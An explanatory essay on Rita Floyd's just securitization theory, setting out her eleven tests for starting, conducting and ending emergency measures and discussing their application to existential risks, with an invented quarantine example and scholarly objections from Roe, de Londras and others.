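# Just Securitization Theory Applied to Existential and Catastrophic Risks

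## What securitization means and why it matters for existential risk

Just securitization theory is a set of moral tests for the emergency measures that governments and other groups take in the name of security. Rita Floyd, who works on conflict and security at the University of Birmingham, set out its main version in her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*. She modeled the tests on the just war tradition, which addresses when a war may begin and how the parties may fight it. She deals mostly with measures short of war, such as mass surveillance, lockdowns, detention and extra police powers. Existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, are a hard case for such tests. The stakes are so high that almost any measure can look minor by comparison, while the danger is often uncertain and distant.

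The word "securitization" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1980s and early 1990s, their field was debating what counted as security. Traditionally, it meant defending the state against military attack, but a newer generation wanted to include poverty, human rights and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver instead asked what politicians are doing when they call something a security problem, and whether it is wise to let them do it more often. He, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full model in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

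### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization starts when an influential actor, typically a minister or a government, declares that something valuable will not survive unless people act at once. The Copenhagen School calls the thing in need of protection the referent object. It is often the state, but it can also be a nation's identity, an industry or an ecosystem. The declaration on its own is only a "securitizing move". The move succeeds when a relevant audience, such as the public or other political or military leaders, accepts it, even if grudgingly. The actor can then break rules that would normally apply, and extraordinary measures follow.

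Wæver describes the declaration as a speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that performs an action as well as describing something, such as making a promise or naming a ship. A leader who says "security" in this sense claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger.

The response to terrorism after September 11, 2001 shows the whole sequence. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Societies accept road deaths as a fact of life, but governments presented terrorism as a leading threat to society and used it to justify wars, the suspension of civil rights and large surveillance programs. One of these programs, Prism, gave American and British intelligence agencies access to millions of emails and live chats held by companies such as Google and Facebook.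 The former contractor Edward Snowden exposed it in June 2013. Floyd compares the outcry that followed with the reaction to the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London two weeks earlier, when critics attacked the security services for failing to stop the two killers. Many people wanted the state to treat terrorism as an emergency, and many were appalled by the measures it had taken to do so.

Most public problems are never securitized. The Copenhagen School calls an issue politicized when it is a matter of ordinary public policy, such as speed limits, open to debate and weighed against other issues for money and attention. Floyd (2019), in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, adds that politicization requires the authorities to give the problem steady and sufficient attention through the ordinary political process, without emergency measures or the language that goes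 with them. Her examples of the tools include diplomacy, foreign aid and criminal law. Doing nothing is a separate option, so a government that ignores a danger has not tried politicization.

Scholars disagree about when securitization is complete. Some consider it complete once the audience accepts the declaration. Floyd also requires action, at least for moral questions. Her *Symposium introduction*, written for a journal's discussion of the book, concentrates on measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. She admits that her approach is somewhat untidy. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she says that she counts milder practices as security elsewhere in her work, but leaves them out of the ethics because a moral theory needs a clearly defined object.

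Paul Roe, a security scholar at Central European University, objects in the symposium that this misplaces the exception. As he reads the Copenhagen School, securitization is abnormal because leaders decide in haste and with little debate. A legislature can approve something brutal after slow, proper deliberation, so harm alone cannot distinguish securitization from ordinary policy. Floyd replies that the declaration of a threat is enough to tell them apart, since harmful ordinary policy lacks one. Her reply works for clear cases. It also matters for pandemic and climate policy, because it means a measure can count as securitization even if a parliament approved it and every legal step was in order. It counts if leaders have declared a threat to survival and people would normally refuse to accept the measure.

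### The preference for desecuritization

Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which leaders end the emergency measures, drop the security language and return the issue to ordinary politics. Lene Hansen, in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), quotes the 1998 book's description of it as the preferred "long-range option", and traces that preference to Wæver's study of Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East could label almost any unwelcome change a threat to the survival of the system and then suppress it, so people who wanted change had to keep their challenges small enough not to set off that response. Western détente policy was meant to reassure those governments so that they would treat more contact with the West as normal. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" He says that this helped to soften the regimes before 1989, but not that it brought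 them down.

His worry extends well beyond dictatorships. According to Floyd, he regards some bad effects as inevitable in any securitization: appeals to necessity dominate the argument, choices narrow and a smaller elite gains power. Since that elite also has the main say over what counts as a threat, it can use the label for its own ends. Hansen adds that emergency powers usually bring a right to secrecy, so the public may never learn the facts that would have led it to demand an end to the emergency. Securitization also damages rights. Floyd, who does not oppose securitization as such, lists lost civil liberties, the alienation of groups under suspicion and the use of lethal force. She gives the example of Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician on his way to work in London in 2005, whom armed police shot dead after wrongly suspecting him of terrorism.

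Floyd accepts all of these drawbacks but still thinks a standing preference for desecuritization is a mistake. The Copenhagen School studies how leaders construct threats and declines to judge whether the threats are real. Wæver grants that many are real but thinks it is more fruitful to study how they are constructed. Floyd argues that leaders who securitize mostly believe they face a real danger, and that an analyst who cannot show they are wrong has little to tell them. In the interview she suggests that the preference for desecuritization grew out of debates about immigration, where the supposed threat was easy to doubt. The threats from climate change and pandemics are harder to doubt, and many scholars who used to recommend desecuritization are now alarmed that governments are doing too little about global warming.

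Part of Wæver's case holds even if the threat is entirely real. In 1995 he opposed treating the environment as a security issue, though he did not deny that environmental dangers were serious. He argued that security thinking brings in the central state, leads people to look for an enemy outside the borders and draws attention away from their own country's contribution to the damage, and that economic policy would probably work better. Floyd's theory accommodates this objection, because one of her tests is whether securitization would do better than less harmful alternatives. She deliberately makes her criteria hard to meet and does not expect many emergencies to meet them. She allows in the book that there may be no real-world example of a securitization that does.

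### Existential risks and existential threats

The word "existential" has two meanings in this subject. The usual definition in the study of existential risk is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's from 2013, which *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) uses to introduce the field. An existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for example if civilization collapsed and no one could ever rebuild it. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for the risk of disasters that do enormous harm across the world, whether or not humanity would eventually recover.

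Nuclear war shows the gap between them. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites a wargame of a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. That would be a global catastrophe by anyone's count. It would be an existential one only if something further happened, such as a nuclear winter severe enough to bring down civilization for good, and Lewis-Jones's argument depends on that possibility. (The game also began with the war already under way, so it gives no estimate of how likely such a war is.)

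Floyd uses "objective existential threat" to mean a danger that is sufficiently likely to destroy a referent object or its essential character. The referent object may be a political or social order, an ecosystem, a non-human species or individual people. The threat is objective in that it exists whether or not anyone has declared it. It need not endanger humanity as a whole. An island state that is about to lose its land to the sea faces an objective existential threat. So does a democracy about to fall to a coup, even if every citizen would survive.

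Conversely, an existential risk might not be the kind of threat that Floyd's theory requires before anyone may resort to emergency measures. Suppose a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Researchers would call this an existential risk because of what is at stake. But Floyd's definition also depends on how probable the harm is, and this risk might well be too improbable to meet it.

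### Humanity as the thing to protect

In 1995, Wæver treated security as a concept about states. He thought that talk of individual or global security used the word without the practices that gave it meaning. By 2009, he and Buzan were writing about "macrosecuritization", in which an actor claims to protect something larger than a state, up to the whole of humanity. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, went further by recommending macrosecuritization.

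Nathan Sears starts from the idea that security means protecting some referent object from threats to its survival. Humans have created dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to extinction, so humanity can take the place in security policy that the state has usually held. He finds the existing frameworks inadequate. National security puts the state first and can make matters worse, as when one country's nuclear arsenal reassures its own leaders but increases the danger for everyone. Human security, which focuses on the safety and welfare of individuals, also has serious limits against these threats. His alternative, "existential security", has the survival of humankind as its central aim. Sears later studied how great powers have historically dealt with such threats.

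Hobson, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Corry, of the University of Leeds, credit Sears with the first explicit account of security in the study of existential risk. But they are much less sure than he is that the logic of security applies to the species in the same way as it does to the state. They first question the word "humanity", because someone has to speak for it, and those who spoke for humanity or civilization in the past often left people out or did violence to them in its name. The word also makes it easy to forget that some groups produce far more of the danger than others, and that some are far more exposed to it.

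Hobson and Corry also object to replacing threats with risks. A threat is imminent and leads directly to harm. A risk may be distant and uncertain, and guarding against it means controlling the conditions that could make harm possible. Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", where this reasoning leads to global surveillance. Anyone whose theory assumes that emergencies end should take this objection seriously, because the conditions under which somebody might misuse a technology do not go away, whereas a government can defeat an invading army and then stand down its own forces.

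Their largest worry is about power. There is no world government to act for humanity, so in practice the most powerful states and their experts would decide what threatens it and how to respond. Hobson and Corry fear a "global security elite" that pursues its own interests and presents them as everyone's. Floyd calls the general problem agent-benefiting securitization, meaning that the main beneficiary is the actor who declares the threat. No one has yet tried a policy of existential security, so Hobson and Corry argue from history and from the concept of security, and they offer their argument as a warning about where Sears's proposal might lead. Lewis-Jones sides with Sears but makes their worry harder to dismiss. He concludes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security, which would leave the institutions Sears wanted to look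 beyond to carry it out.

Someone convinced by Sears would still need to know which measures, if any, the survival of humanity could justify, and what tests should apply to starting, conducting and ending them. Governments have already locked down whole populations against a virus. Other measures, used or proposed, include binding carbon rules, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, watching everyone to catch the few who might build a weapon of mass killing, stopping the development of advanced AI by force, and racing or sabotaging a rival state's AI projects. All of them would do some harm, and the people in charge would have a strong incentive to call them necessary.

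## The tests for starting, carrying out and ending emergency measures

Floyd's theory has eleven criteria: five for starting securitization, three for carrying it out and three for ending it. The first two groups correspond to the just war rules on going to war (*jus ad bellum*) and on conduct during war (*jus in bello*). Some recent versions of just war theory add rules on how to end a war (*jus terminatio*) and on what the parties owe each other afterwards (*jus post bellum*).

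War and securitization both involve extraordinary measures, and leaders have used both to advance dubious political aims. Floyd also gives the just war tradition some authority because scholars have worked on it for centuries and broadly agree on what matters. It has also influenced military training and public debate, notably over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Critics say the tradition makes war look like an ethical choice. Floyd replies that its historical aim was to make wars rarer and less destructive, and she has the same aim for securitization. But killing is part of every war and only some securitizations, so some just war rules need more than a change of wording.

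Some just war rules concern consequences, such as the requirement that a war have a reasonable hope of success. Others can forbid an act even if it would have the best outcome. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) gives the example of tactics that target civilians. Floyd's list contains both kinds of rule, so an emergency measure against an extinction risk can fail the tests even if it would save the most lives.

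| Stage | Floyd's test | Just war rule it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | Just cause |
| Starting | Just referent | Just cause |
| Starting | Right intention | Right intention |
| Starting | Proportionality | Proportionality of going to war |
| Starting | Chance of success | Reasonable hope of success |
| Carrying out | Proportionality | Proportionality and necessity in fighting |
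| Carrying out | Necessity | Proportionality and necessity in fighting |
| Carrying out | Discrimination | Separating soldiers from civilians |
| Ending | Timing | Rules on ending a war and on the peace that follows |
| Ending | Public termination | Rules on ending a war and on the peace that follows |
| Ending | Restorative measures | Rules on ending a war and on the peace that follows |

Floyd's tests omit two familiar just war rules. She moves last resort into her account of when securitization becomes a duty, and she leaves out the rule that only a legitimate authority may act because actors other than states can securitize too.

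### The threat

The just reason for securitization is an objective existential threat. Together with the just referent, it makes up the just cause. In *Just Initiation of Securitization*, Floyd (2019) follows the just war philosopher Jeff McMahan in calling just cause the most important principle. A measure must also pass the other tests, and it cannot pass any of them without a just cause.

In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd (2024) explains that by "objective" she means supported by decisive evidence, not certain. She draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between a judgment that is right relative to the facts, which requires knowing everything relevant, and one that is right relative to the evidence, which requires only that the available evidence give decisive reasons for it. Leaders learn the full facts only in hindsight, if at all, so a theory that required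 those facts would let them act only after the event. Governments already act on evidence in this way when they use population projections to plan infrastructure years ahead.

A government can therefore be justified in acting against a danger that later turns out not to have existed, if it investigated properly. Sincere belief is not enough, so a government that acts on a rumor fails the test even if it believes the rumor. The evidence has to come close to the actual facts, and Floyd holds actors culpable if they fail to gather evidence of that quality.

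The threat must be existential, but it does not have to kill anyone. Floyd counts four kinds of harm to people. A threat may kill them directly, or indirectly, as when a lake that feeds a region turns toxic and causes a famine. It may also leave them alive but unable to live as human beings should. Some disabling diseases do this directly, while a coup against a democracy can do it indirectly, by damaging something that people depend on.

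Floyd also classifies threats by where they come from:

- **Agent-intended threats** are ones that somebody directs at somebody else, such as terrorism or a cyberattack on an election.
- **Agent-caused threats** are side effects of what people do, such as climate change. Sometimes the people responsible do not realize that they are causing harm, which Floyd calls obliviousness. In other cases they fail to guard against harm that they could have foreseen, which she calls harmful neglect.
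- **Agent-lacking threats** do not originate with human beings at all. An asteroid on course for Earth is one, and so is a disease that mosquitoes carry.

She relies on an example from the philosopher David Miller for the idea of foreseeable harm. A man fires an air rifle in a wood and hits a passer-by. He cannot escape responsibility by saying he thought the wood was empty, because a reasonable person would know it might not be.

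Real dangers do not always fit one category. In the journal symposium by Floyd, Loader and colleagues, the criminologist Ian Loader lists pandemics as agent-lacking, alongside floods. A published summary of a 2021 talk by Floyd describes Covid-19 as agent-caused. Both descriptions are partly right, since a virus may come from nature but people's behavior spreads it. Jessica Wolfendale, a philosopher at Marquette University, finds all three categories in the threat that white supremacy poses to African Americans. Police officers who use excessive force intend to harm, judges and prosecutors may cause harm without intending it, and neglect in the health system makes ordinary diseases deadlier.

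The origin of a threat affects what else one could try before resorting to emergency measures, though not whether the threat is real. As Floyd observes, when someone is behind a threat, it always remains possible to persuade them to stop. Persuasion is not possible when the threat is, for example, an asteroid.

### Who or what may be defended

A real threat gives no one the right to securitize unless the thing threatened deserves protection. Floyd considers this thing, the referent object, just if it meets basic human needs, meaning the necessary components of human well-being, including physical health and autonomy. Human beings qualify because they are valuable in themselves, and everything else qualifies only by serving them. An ecosystem or a species must contribute to the needs of a sufficiently large group of people. A political order must meet a minimum of its own people's needs and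 respect those of outsiders.

Because autonomy is one of the basic needs, Floyd concludes that democracies are the only states that qualify as just referents. A dictatorship facing a revolution therefore has no right to use emergency measures to save itself, even if the danger to the regime is real.

Floyd (2024), in *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, argues that even an unjust state may, and at times must, use emergency measures to protect its population, provided that the people are morally innocent in the relevant sense. A government's past wrongs do not release it from its duties, just as a man who has committed one murder is still bound by the law against murder. However, such a government may strengthen itself in the process. If it repels an invader, it saves the regime along with the people, so somebody has to judge whether the regime or the invader is the lesser evil for them.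 For dangers that threaten everyone's life, the restriction to democracies excludes less than it first appears to, because the people at risk are just referents whoever governs them.

### Motives, costs and prospects

Right intention means that the actors who declare the emergency sincerely intend to protect the thing they named. Floyd relies on this test and on the just referent to rule out agent-benefiting securitization. In an interview called *The ethics of securitisation*, she gives an example from her doctoral research. Under President Clinton, the United States treated the environment as a security issue, but in practice this mostly meant that the Department of Defense cleaned up its own toxic bases. She thinks the cleanup was good, but it put neither the environment nor people's safety first. Matt McDonald, who teaches international relations at the University of Queensland, notes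 in a 2020 review of Floyd that motives are hard to establish, which is an old objection to just war theory that also applies to hers.

Proportionality at this stage requires the expected good of the whole undertaking to exceed its expected harm. The only good that counts is the one named in the just cause, so a government that closes the borders to keep out a disease cannot count the benefits to domestic farmers. The harms are not limited in this way, which tilts the calculation against securitization. Floyd also points out that some just causes are too small to permit securitization. Losing a state or an ecosystem is a sufficient reason only if it would severely undermine human well-being.

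The test of success differs most from its just war counterpart. Just war theorists require a reasonable hope that a war will achieve its aim, whereas Floyd requires securitization to have a better chance of dealing with the threat than less harmful options, mainly ordinary politics and deliberate inaction.

The difference came out in Floyd's exchange with Wolfendale, who considered whether a movement such as Black Lives Matter could justly use civil disobedience, sabotage or even violence against white supremacy. Wolfendale thought the test would condemn almost any resistance by a weak group to a strong and unjust state, including the slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which had no reasonable prospect of success and which people now regard as heroic. Wolfendale proposed qualifying the test for such groups or dropping it. Floyd replied that Wolfendale had misunderstood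 the theory, which sets no absolute standard of success. Resistance can pass if it is more likely to remove the threat than lawsuits and elections are.

Her answer lets the uprisings pass the test, but it also makes the test easier for governments to pass. An emergency measure with a 2 percent chance of success passes if the best ordinary policy has a 1 percent chance. Proportionality gives some protection, because a low chance of success reduces the expected good. It gives much less when the danger is enormous, because even a small chance of preventing it can outweigh a great deal of harm.

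A measure that passes all five tests is permissible but not required. Floyd compares this to having six children in Britain, which she is free to do but has no duty to do.

### Carrying out the measures

The tests for conduct apply to the people who carry out securitization, such as police, soldiers and health officials, and to the particular measures they use. Some of their acts can be unjustified even when the decision to securitize was justified.

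Proportionality means something different when carrying out emergency measures than when starting them. In *Just Conduct in Securitization*, Floyd (2019) requires that measures suit the threat, without going beyond it or targeting some other issue. Lethal force may therefore be used only against lethal threats. In 2018 the United States responded to a caravan of Central American migrants by putting armed personnel on the Mexican border, with permission to kill if necessary. Floyd says her theory forbids this. The rule also limits what a state may do in a real emergency, because a threat can be existential without being lethal. If a foreign government endangered a democracy's existence by manipulating its elections, the democracy could not justly respond with lethal air strikes.

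Necessity has three parts. There must be good reason to think the measures will work against the threat. They must aim to cause or risk as little overall harm as possible. And they must do less harm to the referent object than it would suffer if the authorities abandoned securitization. This last requirement is a serious one for counterterrorism. In *The ethics of securitisation*, Floyd points to the damage it has done to privacy, free expression and the rule of law, and says the ultimate question is whether counterterrorism or terrorism has done more harm to the integrity of democracy.

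In war, discrimination means distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Most emergencies have no soldiers on the other side, so Floyd turns the rule into a list of rights that the authorities must respect even when they deal with suspects, including the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary detention. But she prohibits "total disregard" for these rights in a just securitization rather than every infringement of them, and McDonald's review of her book quotes a passage where she says that torture is sometimes morally permissible.

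### Ending the emergency

Starting securitization is optional, but ending it is a duty. Just securitization must end when the authorities have neutralized the original threat and any new, related existential threats, while unjust securitization must end immediately.

The authorities should ideally announce the end of emergency measures publicly, and they must stop both the measures and the security language at once. Otherwise the emergency powers can stay in place after people stop paying attention to the emergency. Floyd (2019), in *Just Termination of Securitization*, treats desecuritization as a set of actions over a limited period, so outsiders can identify it and judge whether the authorities did it properly.

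Her final test is that the authorities should afterwards repair the relationships that securitization has damaged, so that they do not need to securitize again and their opponents do not respond with a securitization of their own. To decide who is responsible for this, she uses Miller's account of remedial responsibility, which gives the duty to put a bad situation right to those with some connection to it, such as having caused it or being able to fix it.

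Floyd judges the ending of an emergency separately from what came before. A government that had every reason to declare an emergency can still end it badly, and if it had no right to declare one, ending it well does not make the emergency just in retrospect.

### An invented quarantine

An invented example can show how the eleven tests work together. All the numbers in it are made up.

A new virus appears in a city of 800,000 people, in a democracy of 20 million. It kills about one in ten of those it infects. Health officials estimate that 2,000 residents have it and that it has not spread beyond the city. If it does, they expect it to kill 100,000 people in the rest of the country. Testing, contact tracing and sick pay for people who stay at home would have a 30 percent chance of containing it. A compulsory six-week quarantine of the whole city, with soldiers on the roads, would have a 60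 percent chance. The quarantine would not reduce deaths from the virus within the city. It would cause an estimated 1,500 extra deaths there, mostly among residents who missed medical treatment, and many others would lose their income.

**Just reason.** The virus is a direct lethal threat, and an agent-lacking one if it came from nature. Even with the ordinary measures in place, it has a 70 percent chance of escaping, which is high on any reasonable reading of Floyd's test.

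The government meets the **just referent** test because it says it is protecting the people of the country, and human beings always qualify. This would be true even if the country were a dictatorship.

**Right intention.** Even if the city supports the opposition and an election is due in two months, the government could be sincere in closing it. Its sincerity would be much more doubtful if it had refused to close a city full of its own supporters during a similar outbreak the year before.

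**Proportionality.** The expected number of deaths outside the city is 70,000 with the ordinary measures (70 percent of 100,000) and 40,000 with the quarantine, so the quarantine's expected good is 30,000 lives saved. It passes the test because this outweighs 1,500 deaths, the lost income and six weeks of confinement for 800,000 people. The police may also expect to catch smugglers at the roadblocks, but this does not count toward the expected good.

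The quarantine passes the chance-of-success test because a 60 percent chance is better than 30 percent. It would also pass if the figures were 20 and 10 percent, although the expected saving would then be only 10,000 lives.

Emergency measures must be proportionate. For example, the government may use phone records to trace the contacts of infected people, but not to look for tax evaders, because that would use the emergency to deal with another issue.

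**Necessity.** Suppose army medics could bring medicines and dialysis machines to residents who need them, reducing the extra deaths from 1,500 to 900 without making the virus more likely to escape. The original plan would then fail the necessity test, and the government would have to adopt the less harmful version.

The government must also ask whether the quarantine does less harm to the referent object than calling it off would. It clearly does if the referent object is the whole country, since 900 deaths are far fewer than 30,000, but not if it is the city's residents, who suffer all the harm while the people saved live elsewhere. If the government told the residents that it was closing the city for their own protection, it would fail this test, and if it knew this was false, it would also fail the test of right intention. The choice of referent object can therefore change the verdict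 on the same quarantine.

**Discrimination.** Residents must have some way to challenge their confinement, or it may become arbitrary detention. Soldiers may not shoot a resident who runs for the cordon. Only about one resident in 400 carries the lethal virus, so the runner probably threatens nobody, and soldiers could catch and isolate even an infected runner.

Under the timing test, a quarantine must end if the virus is gone after six weeks. If a dangerous new strain has appeared by then, it counts as a related threat, and the quarantine may continue as long as it still passes the other tests.

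Suppose instead that two weeks in, new blood tests reveal many mild infections that doctors had missed. The virus is far less deadly than anyone thought, and officials cut their forecast for the rest of the country from 100,000 deaths to 1,000. The quarantine is now expected to save only 300 lives, while the remaining four weeks would cause about 600 deaths, so it has to end at once. It was still right to begin it, because the evidence at the time supported it. A government that already had the test results and ignored them could not use that defense.

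In a public termination, ministers announce that the emergency is over. They send the soldiers home, delete the phone records and stop describing the city as a danger to the nation.

**Restorative measures.** The government might compensate residents for lost wages and act against any hostility they face elsewhere in the country. It might also open an inquiry into the 900 deaths.

No government would have such tidy estimates in the first week of an outbreak, or much time to discuss them. Loader sees this as a problem for the whole theory, because securitization is a call to act without delay, while the tests require leaders to gather evidence and compare several possible futures. He also expects many leaders to deny that they are securitizing anything so that they can ignore the tests. Floyd takes the shortage of time more seriously than the denials, but she thinks it arises less often than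 he suggests. She notes that in Britain a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with symptoms stay at home for seven days and the legal start of the lockdown. She also points to the ethics of war, which leaders often abuse. Because its terms are familiar, they still usually feel obliged to justify their wars, and the public can judge the justification. If the tests for securitization became equally familiar, they might have some of the same effect. That is plausible for emergencies that develop over days or weeks, but for one that develops in hours, governments would have to gather the evidence and compare the possible futures in advance.

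### Roe on managing threats

Roe objects that Floyd defines securitization by the harm it does and not by how leaders decide on it, and he thinks this makes her subject too narrow. He distinguishes three ways of dealing with a threat, which he calls elimination, management and transformation. In his example, disaffected young people commit a wave of burglaries. The police can eliminate the threat by arresting the burglars. Homeowners can manage it by putting up fences and alarms, which make break-ins harder but leave the burglars at large. Youth centers could transform the situation that produced the crime by teaching the young people skills for meaningful work.

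Floyd's theory deals mainly with eliminating threats, on the model of defeating an enemy in war. Roe accepts that harmful measures are sometimes necessary, but he thinks much security work does not involve such harm. Switzerland, for instance, manages the threat of invasion with mass reserves that would inflict heavy losses on an occupier, rather than planning to destroy a possible invader's army in advance. Managing a threat can also be violent. Roe reads the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly as an attempt to manage the risk that weapons would one day reach unknown terrorists. He wonders whether Floyd has produced a theory of just harm rather than a theory of just securitization.

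Floyd first replies that Roe's objections contradict each other. She argues that if her definition is too narrow, as he claims, it must at least separate securitization from ordinary politics, which he says it fails to do. But a definition can be too narrow in some cases and too broad in others. Defining a bird as "an animal that flies", for example, excludes penguins and includes bats. Floyd's better reply is that ordinary policy doesn't involve declaring a threat.

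She concedes more about management. She agrees that including it would describe practice more fully and accurately, and says that it needs an ethics too. She left it out because the most harmful measures are the hardest to justify, and she wanted to begin with the hard cases. She adds that a theory of just securitization could cover management more easily if one defined securitization by how leaders make decisions, as Roe prefers. She would classify transformation as desecuritization.

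### De Londras on permanent law

Fiona de Londras, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, gives an example of what the theory misses. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which the United States had proposed. It obliged every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism and set up a committee to monitor compliance. Nearly all states reported on their progress within months. Later obligations required states to make incitement to terrorism a crime, collect data on airline passengers and build biometric databases.

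De Londras is certain that this was a response to a declared threat and that it has reduced people's rights, but she doubts that it was exceptional in the sense Floyd requires. The Security Council asked states to change their normal laws permanently, rather than suspend them for a while. Some of the UN bodies involved have mandates with an end date, but the UN always renews them. De Londras thinks both ways of describing this are bad. If it is not securitization, it must be ordinary politics, even though it leaves national parliaments with little to decide. If it is securitization but not the exceptional sort, then Floyd's tests don't apply to some of the most far-reaching security policy in the world.

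Floyd concedes that many of these measures fall short of her threshold but are still often of doubtful value, so they need an ethical theory other than hers.

She may have conceded more than she had to. Her threshold depends on whether most reasonable people would ordinarily find a measure unacceptable, and a permanent law can cross that line as easily as a temporary one. Compulsory biometric databases might well do so. The theory would then cover such measures, and because they are meant to be permanent, they would be very hard to reconcile with the test of timing. It would still not cover the milder measures, including some that do little harm individually but a lot when governments combine them.

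Floyd is unsure whether a single theory could cover everything, because more harmful measures need stronger justification. She suggests that a theory for managed threats would probably focus more on procedure and give weight to public deliberation and consent. Her current theory requires neither. This gap is likely to matter for lasting risks, since much of the government response to them will be management.

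De Londras also doubts that anyone could undo what the Security Council began, given how many institutions and budgets now depend on it. Floyd thinks it would be difficult but not impossible. One way would be to have the same institutions address a different threat, provided the threat was real and the people or things in danger deserved protection. But she questions whether this would be a morally acceptable way to end securitization, and she leaves open whether the less harmful kind of securitization has to meet all three of her tests for ending it.

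## When emergency action becomes a duty and not only a permission

Meeting Floyd's five tests for starting securitization permits a government to use emergency measures but does not oblige it to. In her second book on the subject, *The Duty to Secure* (2024), she argues that the duty begins once the government has tried less harmful measures and they have failed.

Floyd calls the conditions for this duty "must cause" and gives them as a formula:

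**Must cause = just cause + right intention + proportionality + last resort**

The first three conditions for a duty are also conditions for permission, since nobody can have a duty to do something wrong. The fourth, last resort, replaces the test of success. It normally requires that the alternatives have already failed, whereas the test of success requires only a forecast that emergency measures would do better than the alternatives.

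The duty to use emergency measures therefore depends on an earlier duty to use ordinary ones. Otherwise a government could ignore a threat, never find out whether ordinary measures work, and so never have to do more. Floyd rules this out by arguing that doing nothing is not a plausible response to a real existential threat. She was less strict in 2019, when she suggested that ignoring jihadi terrorism might stop it from frightening people.

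### Why permission comes before duty

In 2019 Floyd compared three versions of "last resort". The strictest requires a government to exhaust every alternative, which would almost never happen because it could always negotiate for another week. The weakest treats emergency measures as a last resort whenever they are the best option. A state that gave them a 51 percent chance of success and ordinary policy a 49 percent chance would then have to choose emergency measures, despite all the harm they would do. Floyd prefers a middle version, in which the state must try the plausible alternatives at least once, though she admits that people may die while it does so.

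Floyd separates permission from duty mainly because of the value of autonomy. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Her example is a nurse who works twelve hours instead of eight so that a colleague can go to a funeral. Such acts are valuable partly because people choose them freely, and Floyd thinks those who face a threat should have some of the same freedom in deciding how to respond. As evidence grows that nothing milder will work, this freedom counts for less, until the reasons for securitization outweigh it.

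She also has practical reasons for wanting states to try ordinary measures first. Suppose securitization looks like the best option against ten threats, but a state has the resources to use it against only five. Ordinary measures would reduce some of the threats and show which ones still require securitization. States also have a duty to protect civil liberties, and a duty to securitize before trying ordinary measures would conflict with it more often.

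The practical reasons for the delay, that forecasts are unreliable and emergency measures are usually harmful, seem stronger than the one about autonomy. The nurse gives up her own time, whereas a government that picks the less promising option risks other people's lives.

### Two challenges to optional rescue

The philosopher Kieran Oberman denies that there are optional wars. He argues that a government should not force its soldiers and taxpayers to bear more of the burden of rescuing foreigners than they have a duty to bear. On his view, it is wrong to fight a humanitarian war that would burden them more than that, and the government must fight one that would burden them less if the war is otherwise just. The same argument would imply that securitization is never optional either.

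Floyd answers him in the chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, which relies partly on the philosopher Justin Weinberg's work on whether governments can go beyond their duty. Weinberg's test is whether failing to act would be unjust. Floyd thinks most reasonable people would say that a state does no injustice if it declines to suffer serious harm for people abroad. Accepting the harm would still be good, so the act is permissible but not required. She adds that voters authorize their representatives to make some decisions without consulting them each time.

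This defends treating burdensome rescues as optional, but it doesn't explain why a rescue that burdens people very little should be optional too. Floyd accepts that the burden of acting affects whether there is a duty to act, and quotes an example of Jeff McMahan's in which a stranger's $1,000 bill is about to blow off a bridge. A passer-by who can stop it by stepping on it ought to do so, but has no duty to go over the edge after it. By the same reasoning, a government that could remove a deadly threat with little burden to anyone would seem to have a duty to do it straight away. Floyd is left with appeals to autonomy and the need for better evidence, and neither is much of a reason to wait when the burden is so small.

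Helen Frowe, another philosopher of war, starts from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Frowe argues that the bystander must divert it unless doing so would seriously damage her own ability to flourish. Floyd replies that her own theory is consistent with this, because diverting the trolley is already the last resort. If someone could drive a car onto the track and jump clear, they should try that first, and the duty to divert the trolley would begin only if the car failed to stop it.

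Floyd's reply assumes that the bystander would still have time to divert the trolley after the car failed. She notes that there might not be time, but says she means the car only as an illustration. For a danger that could end humanity, the lack of time is the main difficulty.

### How long to try ordinary measures

Floyd develops the rule using six invented cases. She assumes that securitization is already permissible in each, though she doesn't endorse every emergency measure she lists.

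| Case | Ordinary measures | Emergency measures | Sign that ordinary measures have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Election:** a foreign state manipulates a democracy's elections | Routine cyber defense, diplomacy, public education | Partial internet shutdown, malware planted in the attacker's systems | Polls show that people still believe the false stories |
| **Jihad terror:** cells are planning attacks | Ordinary policing and criminal law | Detention without trial, wider surveillance | Attacks, including foiled ones, do not decrease |
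| **Immigration collapse:** sudden arrivals overwhelm poorer states | Jobs and development in the countries people are leaving, normal border checks | Detention camps, forced deportation | The number trying to enter does not fall markedly |
| **Climate disaster:** wars and an epidemic linked to warming kill 200,000 people | National targets with international review | Binding limits backed by sanctions and police powers | Emissions do not fall enough to stabilize temperatures |
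| **Dengue threat:** an unprecedented outbreak hits Gabenia, a developing country | Mosquito nets, repellent, public education | Curfews enforced by soldiers, compulsory vaccination | New infections do not fall |
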